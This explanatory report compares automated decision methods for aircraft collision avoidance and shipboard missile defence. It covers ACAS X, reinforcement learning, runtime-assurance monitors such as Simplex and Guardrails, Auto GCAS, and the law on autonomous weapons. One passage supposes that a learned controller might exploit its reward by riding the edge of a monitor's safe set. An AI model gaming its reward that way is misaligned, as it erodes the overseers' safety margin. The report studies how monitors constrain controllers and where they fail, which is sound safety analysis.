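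Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, with plenty of time left, the best action is often to give no advisory yet. An early advisory might send the pilots the wrong way, and a few seconds later it will be clearer which aircraft will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay. In ACAS X, the delay follows from the probabilities and costs, as waiting does in the firing example, and nobody wrote it in as a rule.

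Kochenderfer and colleagues proved in 2010 that, under the given model, no other policy, including one written by hand as rules, can have fewer near-collisions than the optimised one at the same alert rate, or fewer alerts at the same rate of near-collisions. The proof requires that the steps in the table are fine enough.

### From belief state to advisory

In flight, the system does not know the exact state, only the probabilities in its belief state. Once a second, it updates these with new sensor measurements. For each advisory, it then takes the costs stored in the table for all the possible states, weights them by the probabilities, and adds them up. It chooses the advisory with the lowest total:

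chosen action = the a that minimises Σ b(s) × J(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and J(s, a) is the stored cost of taking action a in that state.

An invented example shows how optimising over probabilities differs from using a single best estimate. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the other aircraft will pass above and a 40 per cent chance that it will pass below. Descending carries a penalty of 0.02 if it passes above and 0.30 if it passes below. Climbing carries the reverse penalties, and waiting another second carries a penalty of 0.10 either way. A system that assumed the aircraft would pass above would descend, because the penalty would then be only 0.02. Weighted by the probabilities, the penalty is 0.132 for descending, 0.188 for climbing and 0.10 for waiting, so it is better to wait.

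Real differences in expected cost can be much smaller. In one simulated encounter that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe, the expected cost was 0.044 for descending, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for climbing. The system advised the pilot to descend, and two seconds later to descend faster.

The belief state in that prototype also includes whether the pilot is following the advice. If the aircraft's vertical speed doesn't change as it should, the system lowers the probability that the pilot is responding. It also doesn't need separate conditions for reversing an advisory, like those that prevented TCAS from reversing at Überlingen. It treats a reversal as another action with an expected cost, and chooses it when that cost is the lowest. Whether this would have prevented the collision depends on the model and the costs, but no fixed height difference would have ruled out a reversal.

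ACAS X still contains some human-written rules. According to Katz and colleagues, it adds extra costs to the table's values in flight, for instance to discourage descending near the ground. If another aircraft has sent the message "do not climb", a very large cost makes climbing practically impossible to select. When there are several other aircraft, the system looks each one up separately, finds the worst result for each action, and picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

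The onboard computer does arithmetic on a fixed table, so the same sequence of sensor measurements always produces the same advisories.

As a shortcut, the averaging step values each action as though all uncertainty about the state will disappear one second later. Kochenderfer and colleagues consider this reasonable for collision avoidance, because climbing or descending hardly changes what the sensors can detect, but they warn that it tends to fail when some actions yield much more information than others. Air defence has such actions, including radioing an unidentified aircraft or pointing a better radar at it. The shortcut would ignore the value of what these actions might reveal, so a firing system would need a more demanding calculation.

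### Policies learned in simulation

Each added variable multiplies the size of the table. Adding one with 21 values would turn 2.14 million states into 45 million. Versions of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft can also give horizontal advice, which needs seven variables, and the designers kept the problem manageable by using separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. A single table for all three dimensions would take up terabytes, according to *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022).

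Researchers have tried to compress the tables. One team trained a neural network of a few megabytes to reproduce a table of several gigabytes, but the network could not run once a second, as ACAS X requires. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead stores the table as a compact network of yes-or-no branches. Both methods can only copy a policy that dynamic programming has already found, so neither helps when a problem is too large to solve that way.

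Reinforcement learning can produce a policy without visiting every state. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the cost of each action in a given state. At first its estimates are worthless. The training program runs a simulated encounter, mostly taking the action with the lowest estimated cost and sometimes a random one. After each step, it adds the cost of that step to the network's lowest estimate for the next action, then adjusts the network slightly to bring its original estimate closer to this sum. This method still uses the Bellman equation, but only for the states that the simulation reaches. After a very large number of steps, the estimates may be good enough to act on.

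Another method, proximal policy optimisation, directly adjusts the probability of choosing each action, in small steps. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) found that it was widely used for aircraft collision avoidance.

The benefit is greatest when many objects interact. In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) studied airspace crowded with unmanned aircraft, where avoiding one may mean turning towards another. They kept an existing collision avoidance method and trained a network to correct it. A raid on a ship is similarly difficult, since no table could cover every combination of a dozen missiles, several launchers and nearby friendly aircraft.

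Learning can stop before the system enters service. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought that a system whose behaviour kept changing with experience might be unsuitable where safety depends on standards and certification. They suggested training a policy before deployment, freezing it, and evaluating it like any other.

Even so, Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that such methods are "often brittle" and need careful tuning to make the resulting logic safe. This is partly because dynamic programming calculates a value for every state in the table, however rare, while a learner practises only in the states that the simulation produces. In the tests by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, good logic had about seven near-collisions in every 100,000 simulated encounters. A learner that had become that good would seldom see the failures it most needed to learn from. Designers can simulate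 dangerous encounters more often, but they then have to decide which dangers to include. In a situation unlike any in its training, the network will still produce an answer, which may be a bad one.

### If the model is wrong

A policy is optimal only for the model used to compute it. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested the effect of a wrong model by optimising one version of their logic for pilots who always respond after five seconds. Its near-collision rate was 142 per cent higher when pilots' delays varied at random than when they were always five seconds. A version optimised for random delays performed much better when its model was wrong. Its near-collision rate was 18 per cent lower with five-second delays than with random ones.

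This result partly supports the approach, because including more uncertainty in the model made the logic more robust. Even the version with the wrong pilot model had about half as many near-collisions as TCAS in the same test. But the researchers knew which assumption they were changing, and it is harder to guard against something nobody thought to include. In the 2012 evaluation, ACAS X gave over a third more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, although it gave far fewer overall. The designers had not modelled parallel approaches, so the logic treated aircraft safely following neighbouring paths as threats.

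Missile defence is more exposed to this problem because an attacker might try to defeat the system. The designers of ACAS X could use nine months of radar tracks covering much of the United States, and no pilot in those records was trying to do that. In the firing example, the ship waits because only friendly jets turn away. Suppose the enemy learns this and programs some missiles to turn away briefly and then come back, too late for the ship to fire. Waiting remains the better policy as long as fewer than 16 of the 72 missiles do so. Above that number, the ship should fire at once, but a system using a table built on the old probabilities would still wait.

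Supporters answer that hand-written rules depend on assumptions too, and that those behind TCAS were scattered through the code. A probabilistic model puts them in one place, where critics can challenge them, and engineers can correct the model and recalculate the table in minutes. This is a good answer for errors noticed between attacks, but it doesn't help a ship during the first attack that uses a new tactic.

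### What the cost numbers decide

The other main objection is that the costs contain value judgements that look like technical settings. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of an alert depends on the preferences of the people evaluating the system. They suggest choosing whatever cost produces the desired level of safety, since people find it hard to think in relative costs.

ACAS X's designers did much of their tuning by looking at results. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the aim as performance that is safe, suitable and acceptable to the system's users. In the process described in 2012, experts reviewed simulated encounters, decided what they wanted to change, and had the engineers adjust the logic and rerun everything, six times in all. People judged the actions and changed the logic until they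 found them acceptable, so it is a little too simple to say that designers specify the goals and the computer derives the actions.

With weapons, the judgement concerns whose lives to put at risk. The firing example gave the same penalty, 100, to a missile getting through and to firing at a friendly jet. If the radar data and probabilities stayed the same but the penalty for firing at the jet were 30, the ship should fire immediately. If that penalty were more than 720, the ship should never fire at such a track, even at the last chance.

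Rules contain the same kind of judgement. A minimum speed for automatic fire implies a trade-off between missiles that get through and friendly aircraft shot down, even if nobody has worked out what it is. Supporters therefore say that putting a number on how bad each outcome is makes the judgement easier to see. That is true for an engineer who knows what the numbers mean, but an official who approves a setting of 0.01 may not realise that it makes 100 unnecessary alerts count as much as one near-collision. The designers would have to explain the choice in those terms before anyone could properly agree to it.

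## The case for fixed safety limits around a freer decision-maker

An optimiser weighs its objectives against one another, so a badly chosen weight can lead it to accept a risk that nobody meant to allow. Supporters of runtime assurance doubt that engineers will find all such mistakes before a system enters service. They would let an optimised or learned controller choose freely most of the time, but have a small, separately checked monitor overrule it when it is about to cross one of a few fixed limits.

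ACAS X already has something like a fixed limit, a very large penalty for ignoring a "do not climb" message, but that penalty is part of the calculation it is meant to restrain. Runtime assurance puts the limit outside the calculation, so it still applies when the calculation is wrong.

### Simplex and shielding

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A primary controller normally controls the system, and may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. A backup controller can do much less, perhaps only one manoeuvre, but engineers can check it thoroughly. When a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a limit, a switch sends the backup's command to the controls instead of the primary's.

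The monitor uses only the system's state and the command, regardless of how the command was produced. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the primary controller without checking the monitor again, and a more complicated controller doesn't make the monitor harder to check. This separation doesn't guarantee that they can prove the monitor itself correct.

Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller when a monitor is present. They also advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would do the job, because it adds parts that can fail or be attacked. That advice may well apply to a close-in gun that already works from a short list of conditions.

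In reinforcement learning the same idea is called shielding, after a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. A shield checks each action the learner proposes before it reaches the machine, and either lets it through or substitutes a safe one. Designers usually discourage dangerous actions with penalties instead, but the right size of penalty is hard to find, and a penalty doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid those actions once it is in use.

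A shield can keep a robot from wrecking itself while it experiments during training, and can stay in place afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues consider it an open research question how best to include one in training. One difficulty is that a learner shielded from the consequences of a bad action may not learn to stop proposing it.

### How a monitor knows when to act

A monitor that waited until a limit was broken would be useless. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no driver could stop it. The monitor therefore needs a safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup manoeuvre can keep the system within its limits from then on. For a car whose backup is full braking, the edge of the safe set has a simple formula:

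highest safe speed = √(2 × braking deceleration × distance to the wall)

A car that can brake at 8 m/s² and has 50 m left in which to stop has a highest safe speed of 28.3 m/s. If it is doing 28 m/s and the monitor checks it ten times a second, it is still inside the safe set, but without braking it will be 2.8 m closer by the next check, where the highest safe speed is 27.5 m/s. The monitor therefore has to brake now, which stops the car after 49 m.

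An aircraft has too many variables for such a simple formula, so the monitor usually runs a simulation instead. It predicts the state that would follow from the primary controller's proposed command, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state some seconds ahead. If the simulated path stays within every limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a steady circle in clear air, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, it uses the backup. The end point must be safe because the simulation covers only a limited time, and an aircraft that clears one ridge in that time may be heading for the next.

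If no new backup path passes the test, the system can follow the last one that did. Some engineers therefore argue that even the software proposing backup manoeuvres need not be fully trustworthy, since the monitor checks each proposal before the system relies on it. Others prefer to put most of the effort into verifying a single simple backup.

The choice of backup also determines how much freedom the primary controller has. A monitor that can only climb gently has to interrupt a diving pilot much earlier than one that can pull up hard. Longer simulations also allow more freedom, but small errors in the model grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

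### Blending instead of switching

A hard switch can be abrupt, and near the edge of the safe set it may flick back and forth between the two controllers. One remedy is to hold the backup until the danger has clearly passed. Another is to mix the two commands, which is the approach of Guardrails, a system that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, developed for aircraft. (Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns such research into products.)

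Guardrails first simulates the backup manoeuvre and finds the margin, h, which is the smallest distance from any limit along the whole simulated path. It also counts how far inside the known safe region the path ends, if that is smaller. It then calculates a weight between 0 and 1:

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

command sent = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

The constant β sets how quickly control passes to the backup as the margin shrinks. In an invented example, engineers choose β so that λ halves with every additional 200 ft of margin above a minimum altitude. The pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down, while the backup is a steeply banked level turn at 2 g.

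| Margin | λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ft | 0.06 | 0.6 g |
| 400 ft | 0.25 | 0.9 g |
| 200 ft | 0.50 | 1.25 g |
| 0 ft | 1.00 | 2 g |

At zero margin the backup has complete control, and by definition it can keep the aircraft safe from there. So whatever the pilot commands, the mixture cannot take the aircraft out of the safe set, as long as the real aircraft behaves like the model.

Blending two commands works for controls that can take intermediate values. A launcher either fires or does not, so a monitor over a firing decision would have to switch from one command to the other.

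### Test pilots against Guardrails

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. They ran fourteen scenarios in five flights. In every scenario, a human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

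In one test, Guardrails had to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled back hard, commanding far more. In another, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 ft and then descend below a floor of 18,700 ft. The aircraft stayed between these limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.

A third test used a geofence, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. The pilot flew straight at it. About 25 seconds into the test, Guardrails' commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly alongside the boundary. The pilot then spent another 25 seconds trying to roll into the forbidden area, and Guardrails cancelled almost all of that input. The final tests combined the three kinds of limit and included a ten-minute flight with repeated attempts to exceed them.

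Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate. The altitude and geofence limits held, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded load, but the real aircraft briefly overshot the command in a way the model did not predict. A slightly lower cap would probably prevent this. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control passed between pilot and backup. The team could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control, but chose not to.

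The guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point, with no wind and no angle between its nose and its direction of flight. A monitor also can't protect against a danger that nobody wrote a limit for. The guardrails did not control airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent this.

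In these flights, the monitor supervised a human pilot, not an AI. The VISTA can also fly under AI control. In a separate experiment, an AI aboard an experimental Air Force jet evaded a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026). Some of the Guardrails result should carry over to an AI, because the monitor treats a command the same way whoever sends it, and a pilot under orders to break the limits is a demanding test. But a learned controller might do things that no pilot did in those five flights, such as changing its commands many times a second or spending the whole flight at the edge of the safe set because its reward is highest there.

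### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also supervises a person and has been in service much longer. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

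Before Auto GCAS, which flies the recovery itself, the Air Force tried warning pilots. Engineers fitted six different warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, Amy Burns of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Air Force Magazine. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the alarms, and conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off because they found them premature.

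Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system works out where the aircraft is, builds a profile of the highest ground ahead, and keeps calculating the path a recovery would take if it began now. The autopilot takes over when that path touches the profile plus a buffer. Edwards AFB describes the recovery as an abrupt roll upright and a pull of about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A conscious pilot can pull harder or override the system.

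In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while the instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

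Preventing collisions is nevertheless the last of the system's three design priorities. The first is to do no harm, so the system stays off when the aircraft is refuelling in the air or flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The second is not to interfere with the pilot, so the system stays off during landings, and pilots can select a smaller buffer for low flying or turn the system off.

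The order makes sense because pilots may switch off a system they distrust. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so. A version that intervened more readily could therefore prevent fewer collisions.

For the same reason, the system acts very late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at many angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. Researchers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. From the results, they set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts later does not get in the pilot's way.

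Burns said the team designed Auto GCAS to step in with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available. At its average rate of descent, the student's aircraft would fall roughly 700 ft in 0.8 seconds. A person could not reliably act that quickly, but a computer that has already calculated the recovery can.

The F-22's version keeps the recovery manoeuvre but uses a preset altitude instead of a terrain scan. This limit is simpler to check, but an altitude that is high enough for a shallow descent may be too low for a steep, fast dive.

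Development testing covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This result supports 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 560 pull-ups, but only in situations like those tested.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's official count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Both counts are undated, but they are later than a laboratory count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots that included a save in July 2020. Auto GCAS has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

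This is strong evidence that a simple monitor can act safely when a person has no time to. But it comes from a problem that suits the method unusually well, because the terrain is mapped and does not move.

### Limits that a monitor cannot measure

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the system is getting close to it. The Air Force faced this problem when it extended the idea to collisions between fighters. The mid-air version chooses among nine manoeuvres, and the two aircraft exchange data continuously to agree on an escape. It performed well in flight tests in 2017, but years later it still needed a suitable encrypted data link to give each aircraft the other's position, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The software was ready but lacked a measurement it needed, even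 though it only had to track friendly aircraft that would report their own positions.

Some limits on a missile defence system are easy to check. A monitor can stop a gun from firing outside a set arc, beyond a set range or towards the known position of another ship, and it can cap the number of interceptors in one salvo. These limits would hold even if a learned controller went badly wrong, and they could confine the effects of a malfunction to a small area.

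The rule "never fire at a friend" differs from an altitude limit because no sensor directly measures whether a target is friendly. The system can only estimate that probability from the track and any reply to an IFF query. Altitude readings also contain errors, but engineers can usually bound them and add a buffer. If the altimeter may be wrong by up to 50 ft, they can raise the floor by 50 ft and keep the guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues describe more general methods that preserve the guarantee despite wind and other disturbances. The monitor simulates every disturbance within stated bounds and acts if any of them would break a limit.

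That sort of caution doesn't work for identifying targets, because a monitor that blocked every shot that might conceivably hit a friend would almost never let the weapon fire. The monitor therefore has to allow some probability of error, which makes the hard limit another threshold on an uncertain estimate.

Designers can use a measurable substitute, but the protection is then only as good as that substitute. Suppose a monitor forbids automatic fire at anything slower than 700 m/s, which is faster than almost any friendly jet flies. The ship could still fire automatically at the Moskit, but not at the Kalibr, which flies at close to an airliner's speed.

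An IFF reply is another possible substitute. If 1,000 friendly jets pass the ship and ten have broken transponders, a monitor that blocks fire at any track with a valid reply would protect 990 jets from even the worst decision-maker. It would not protect the other ten, which are the ones a decision-maker is most likely to mistake for missiles.

An independent source of evidence would help with those ten. If the monitor relied on the same radar track and IFF equipment as the controller, one bad input could cause both to make the same error, however carefully engineers had checked the monitor's code. Separate sensors or flight plans would make a shared error less likely, although an enemy might learn to imitate whatever the monitor accepts as proof that an aircraft is friendly.

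The geographical check in the deterministic layer that BAE Systems proposes can be almost as dependable as Auto GCAS's terrain check. But a rule that permits fire only at hostile targets still needs something to decide which targets are hostile.

The monitor also needs a fallback action for when it intervenes. Auto GCAS has a recovery that nearly always leaves the aircraft better off. A monitor over a weapon would most naturally block the shot, but that may not be safe for a ship under attack.

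## The case for human judgement and legal limits

Supporters of legal limits think better measurements are not enough to decide whether to fire at a target. A radar can measure speed and heading, but whether a shot is lawful also depends on who else is nearby and what the shot would achieve. The strictest version of this view holds that no algorithm should use force unless a person has approved the particular target. A more common version would let machines fire without that approval at a few kinds of object, in a limited area and for a limited time.

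The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, takes the more permissive view. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon much as US policy does. After a person activates the weapon, it fires when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. Crude weapons without AI, even landmines, count. The definition applies whether the weapon finds a match by checking a list of conditions or by calculating probabilities, so a navy that replaced its gun's rules with an optimiser would face the same legal questions as before.

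### What the law asks of an attacker

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Some objects are military by nature, including missiles, tanks and warships. Others become military only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then returns to carrying only civilians before an autonomous weapon strikes it. A weapon that identifies the bus by matching it to a target profile would not detect the change. A missile never becomes a civilian object in this way, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

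That suits missile defence better than almost any other use of autonomy. But a weapon intended only for use against missiles can still hit a civilian airliner that matches a missile's profile. The principle protects friendly jets even less, because it exists to protect civilians. Their crews depend on the commander's wish not to kill them, and on whatever condition or numerical penalty represents that wish in the software.

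Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is usually easy to judge over open sea. Over a harbour town, burning debris from an intercept can fall on houses, and so can an interceptor that misses. The commander has to weigh that risk against what the missile would otherwise hit, which might be an empty pier or a ship carrying 300 people.

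An optimiser could judge proportionality only if somebody had told it how to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The right weighting may change during a battle, for instance when only one ship in the fleet still has a working radar. A short rule about speed and heading needs no weighting because it leaves proportionality out, so that judgement depends on the person who chose where to switch the system on.

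Engineers could add the population below and the value of the target to the calculation, and the result might be better than a frightened officer's guess. The ICRC would still object. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but argues that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. States are abstract entities, it reasons, so the law works through human decisions, and some legal duties apply expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

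The ICRC rejects the idea that the machine makes the "decision", because a person always decides to launch the weapon. *Machines Under Command* also holds the commander responsible, but uses this to defend automatic fire, while the ICRC uses it to argue for restrictions, on the grounds that commanders can answer properly for an attack only if they could judge it beforehand. Neither says much about what should happen to a commander who judged carefully but whose weapon still shot down an airliner.

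### How limits make advance judgement possible

A commander who can't approve each shot can still judge the situation in advance, provided that the facts stay much the same until the weapon fires. Limits on time and place make this more likely. Suppose that unexpected civilian aircraft enter a ship's sector at random, one every ten hours on average. (The rate is invented.) The chance that at least one has entered since the commander last checked is:

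chance = 1 − e^(−hours since the check ÷ 10)

After 15 minutes the chance is 2.5 per cent, and after 24 hours it is 91 per cent. If the ship moves to a sector with twice the traffic, the chance after one hour rises from 10 to 18 per cent. These figures are the same for every kind of software. Frequent checks also have a drawback, because a crew that renews its permission to fire every 15 minutes during a three-week patrol must do so about 2,000 times, and is likely to start doing it out of habit.

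According to the ICRC, armed forces already generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, and mostly where there are no civilians. An operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends turning such practices into law, with limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example by allowing the weapons only where no civilians are present. It also recommends requiring supervision that allows a person to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

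A warship escorting merchant vessels could not literally meet the condition about civilians, because it is there to protect them. A treaty would need to word that limit carefully, perhaps by referring only to civilians whom the weapon's own fire could reach.

### Bode and Watts on the erosion of control

Bode and Watts doubt that supervision achieves as much as governments assume. At least 89 armed forces operate air defence systems, and the debate about autonomous weapons has mostly treated these systems as unproblematic because they work under strict limits. Bode and Watts argue that human control over them has become "meaningless". In a single engagement, the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. Over decades, people have also come to mean less by "control" with each task that designers have handed to the machine. Operators who once actively controlled the system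 now watch it, in roles that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex".

Bode and Watts think that a new standard for how much a person should do has gradually grown out of practice, without being announced, and that it makes a reduced role seem appropriate. This matters for diplomacy because a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" would change very little if states understood the phrase to mean what a Phalanx operator does now.

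Bode and Watts want the law to require anyone supervising such a weapon to understand how it chooses targets, including known weaknesses such as a tendency to misclassify tracks. Operators would also need sufficient understanding of the situation, the ability to scrutinise the machine's choice rather than simply trust it, and the ability to abort the use of force. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, whereas supporters of rules written in advance would have people make most of the judgements earlier, when they write the rules.

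These requirements are hard to meet in the time available. A Phalanx operator would have about five seconds for scrutiny between lock-on and firing against an 850 m/s missile, and about 18 seconds against a slower Kalibr. If a treaty applied the requirements strictly to every shot, it might allow automatic fire against the slower missile but forbid it against the faster one, where the crew needs it most.

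The evidence for the erosion is also uneven. Bode and Watts's catalogue contains more information about the equipment than about how crews use it. Their account of operators losing control relies mainly on case studies of systems that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, which can show how supervision fails but not how often.

### Three meanings of predictability

The ICRC's August 2026 working paper supports banning weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and requiring "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability". An earlier ICRC paper (2026) proposes banning systems whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. These phrases combine three separate demands: that the designer can predict what the system will do, that the operator can understand it well enough to supervise it, and that someone can limit its effects.

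A weapon can meet some of these demands and fail others. A designer can predict exactly what will set off a landmine, and any soldier can understand how it works, yet it may lie in the ground for years and then kill a child. By contrast, a ship's gun could be controlled by a neural network that nobody can interpret, with mechanical stops that confine it to an arc of empty sea and a timer that switches it off after two minutes. Nobody could say which tracks it would fire at, but the crew would know roughly where its shells could land.

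People can easily predict and understand the behaviour of a system that follows a short list of rules. Designers can work through every combination of four conditions, and a crew can memorise the rules. TCAS lost much of this advantage as engineers added exceptions, until only a few people really understood its code.

A stored table of probabilistic decisions is in one respect easier for designers to inspect than a large rule set, because an engineer can look up the action for any state, but operators will find its decisions harder to understand. A crew may know that the system fires above 95 per cent without knowing why a particular track scored 96. The best action may also be to wait, as in the earlier firing example, and an officer watching a missile approach can be unable to tell whether the system is waiting for good reason or has broken down. The system could display its reason, but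 reading it would take some of the remaining seconds.

An operator can predict how often a system with a randomised policy will take each action over many attacks, but not what it will do in the next one. For example, a system might fire at the first opportunity 70 per cent of the time and at the second opportunity otherwise. In 1,000 identical attacks, it would nearly always fire at the first opportunity between 670 and 730 times. If it did not fire at the first opportunity in a particular attack, the operator could not tell whether it had randomly selected the second or failed. Investigators could find out afterwards if the system recorded each random draw.

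The options a system chooses between matter more than whether it chooses randomly. A random choice between two lawful ways of intercepting the same missile raises no new legal question, but a random choice about whether to fire at a track that may be an airliner does. If the evidence does not justify firing, limiting the chance of firing to one in ten does not make the shot lawful.

The strongest official warnings about unpredictability concern learned systems. In a joint appeal, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called machine learning "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and described letting it control autonomous weapons as unacceptably dangerous, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Their description fits a weapon that keeps learning in service,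 but a frozen network doesn't rewrite itself. Nobody may know which inputs will make a frozen network produce a bad output, so the objection to it is mainly about how far testing can find those inputs.

Limits on a system's effects work the same way however the system decides to fire, because they restrict its range, arc of fire, operating time and ammunition. Lawmakers could therefore set them without choosing between rules and probabilities. But these limits do not protect an airliner that strays inside the arc, so the quality of the firing decision still matters.

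### The US exception for defending ships and bases

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against time-critical attacks, which are too fast for the usual process, or saturation attacks, which involve too many threats at once. The exemption covers only local defence, and the system may select only materiel, such as missiles, as its targets. These weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements for testing and human judgement.

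An "operator-supervised" weapon must be designed to let its operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. A gun might meet this definition if its operator can stop it after the first wrong shot, even with no realistic chance of preventing that shot. That could be enough if the gun wastes ammunition on a false echo, but not if the first shot hits an airliner.

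The 2023 revision also exempts supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The usual argument for automatic defence, that sailors will die if the system waits for a person, does not apply directly to a ship with nobody on board.

Watts, in *Written Evidence*, calls the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" ambiguous and possibly elastic. He also notes that the January 2023 revision is valid for up to ten years. The department can amend or cancel it sooner, which makes it a much less durable commitment than a treaty.

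### What the UN talks decided in 2026

States have discussed a treaty on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons and has 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026, the task of its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (CCW, 2025). The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes these weapons in terms close to the ICRC's description, which covers automatic air defence.

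The ICRC considered the group's July 2026 draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected because it did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier limit on targets to objects that are military by nature. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes that report as heavily watered down.

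The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. According to Løvold, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

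States gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The Swiss presidency called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states did not agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference therefore neither banned nor specifically permitted automatic air defence, which remains subject to existing humanitarian law.

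### Would crews be left unprotected?

Opponents of a ban reply that it could get sailors killed. In the earlier example of an 850 m/s missile, adding fifteen seconds for a human decision left the ship no time for a second intercept. A law that required approval for every shot would therefore give an advantage to whoever built the fastest missiles. Human deliberation also adds little if the officer can see only the track and missing IFF reply that the computer has already processed.

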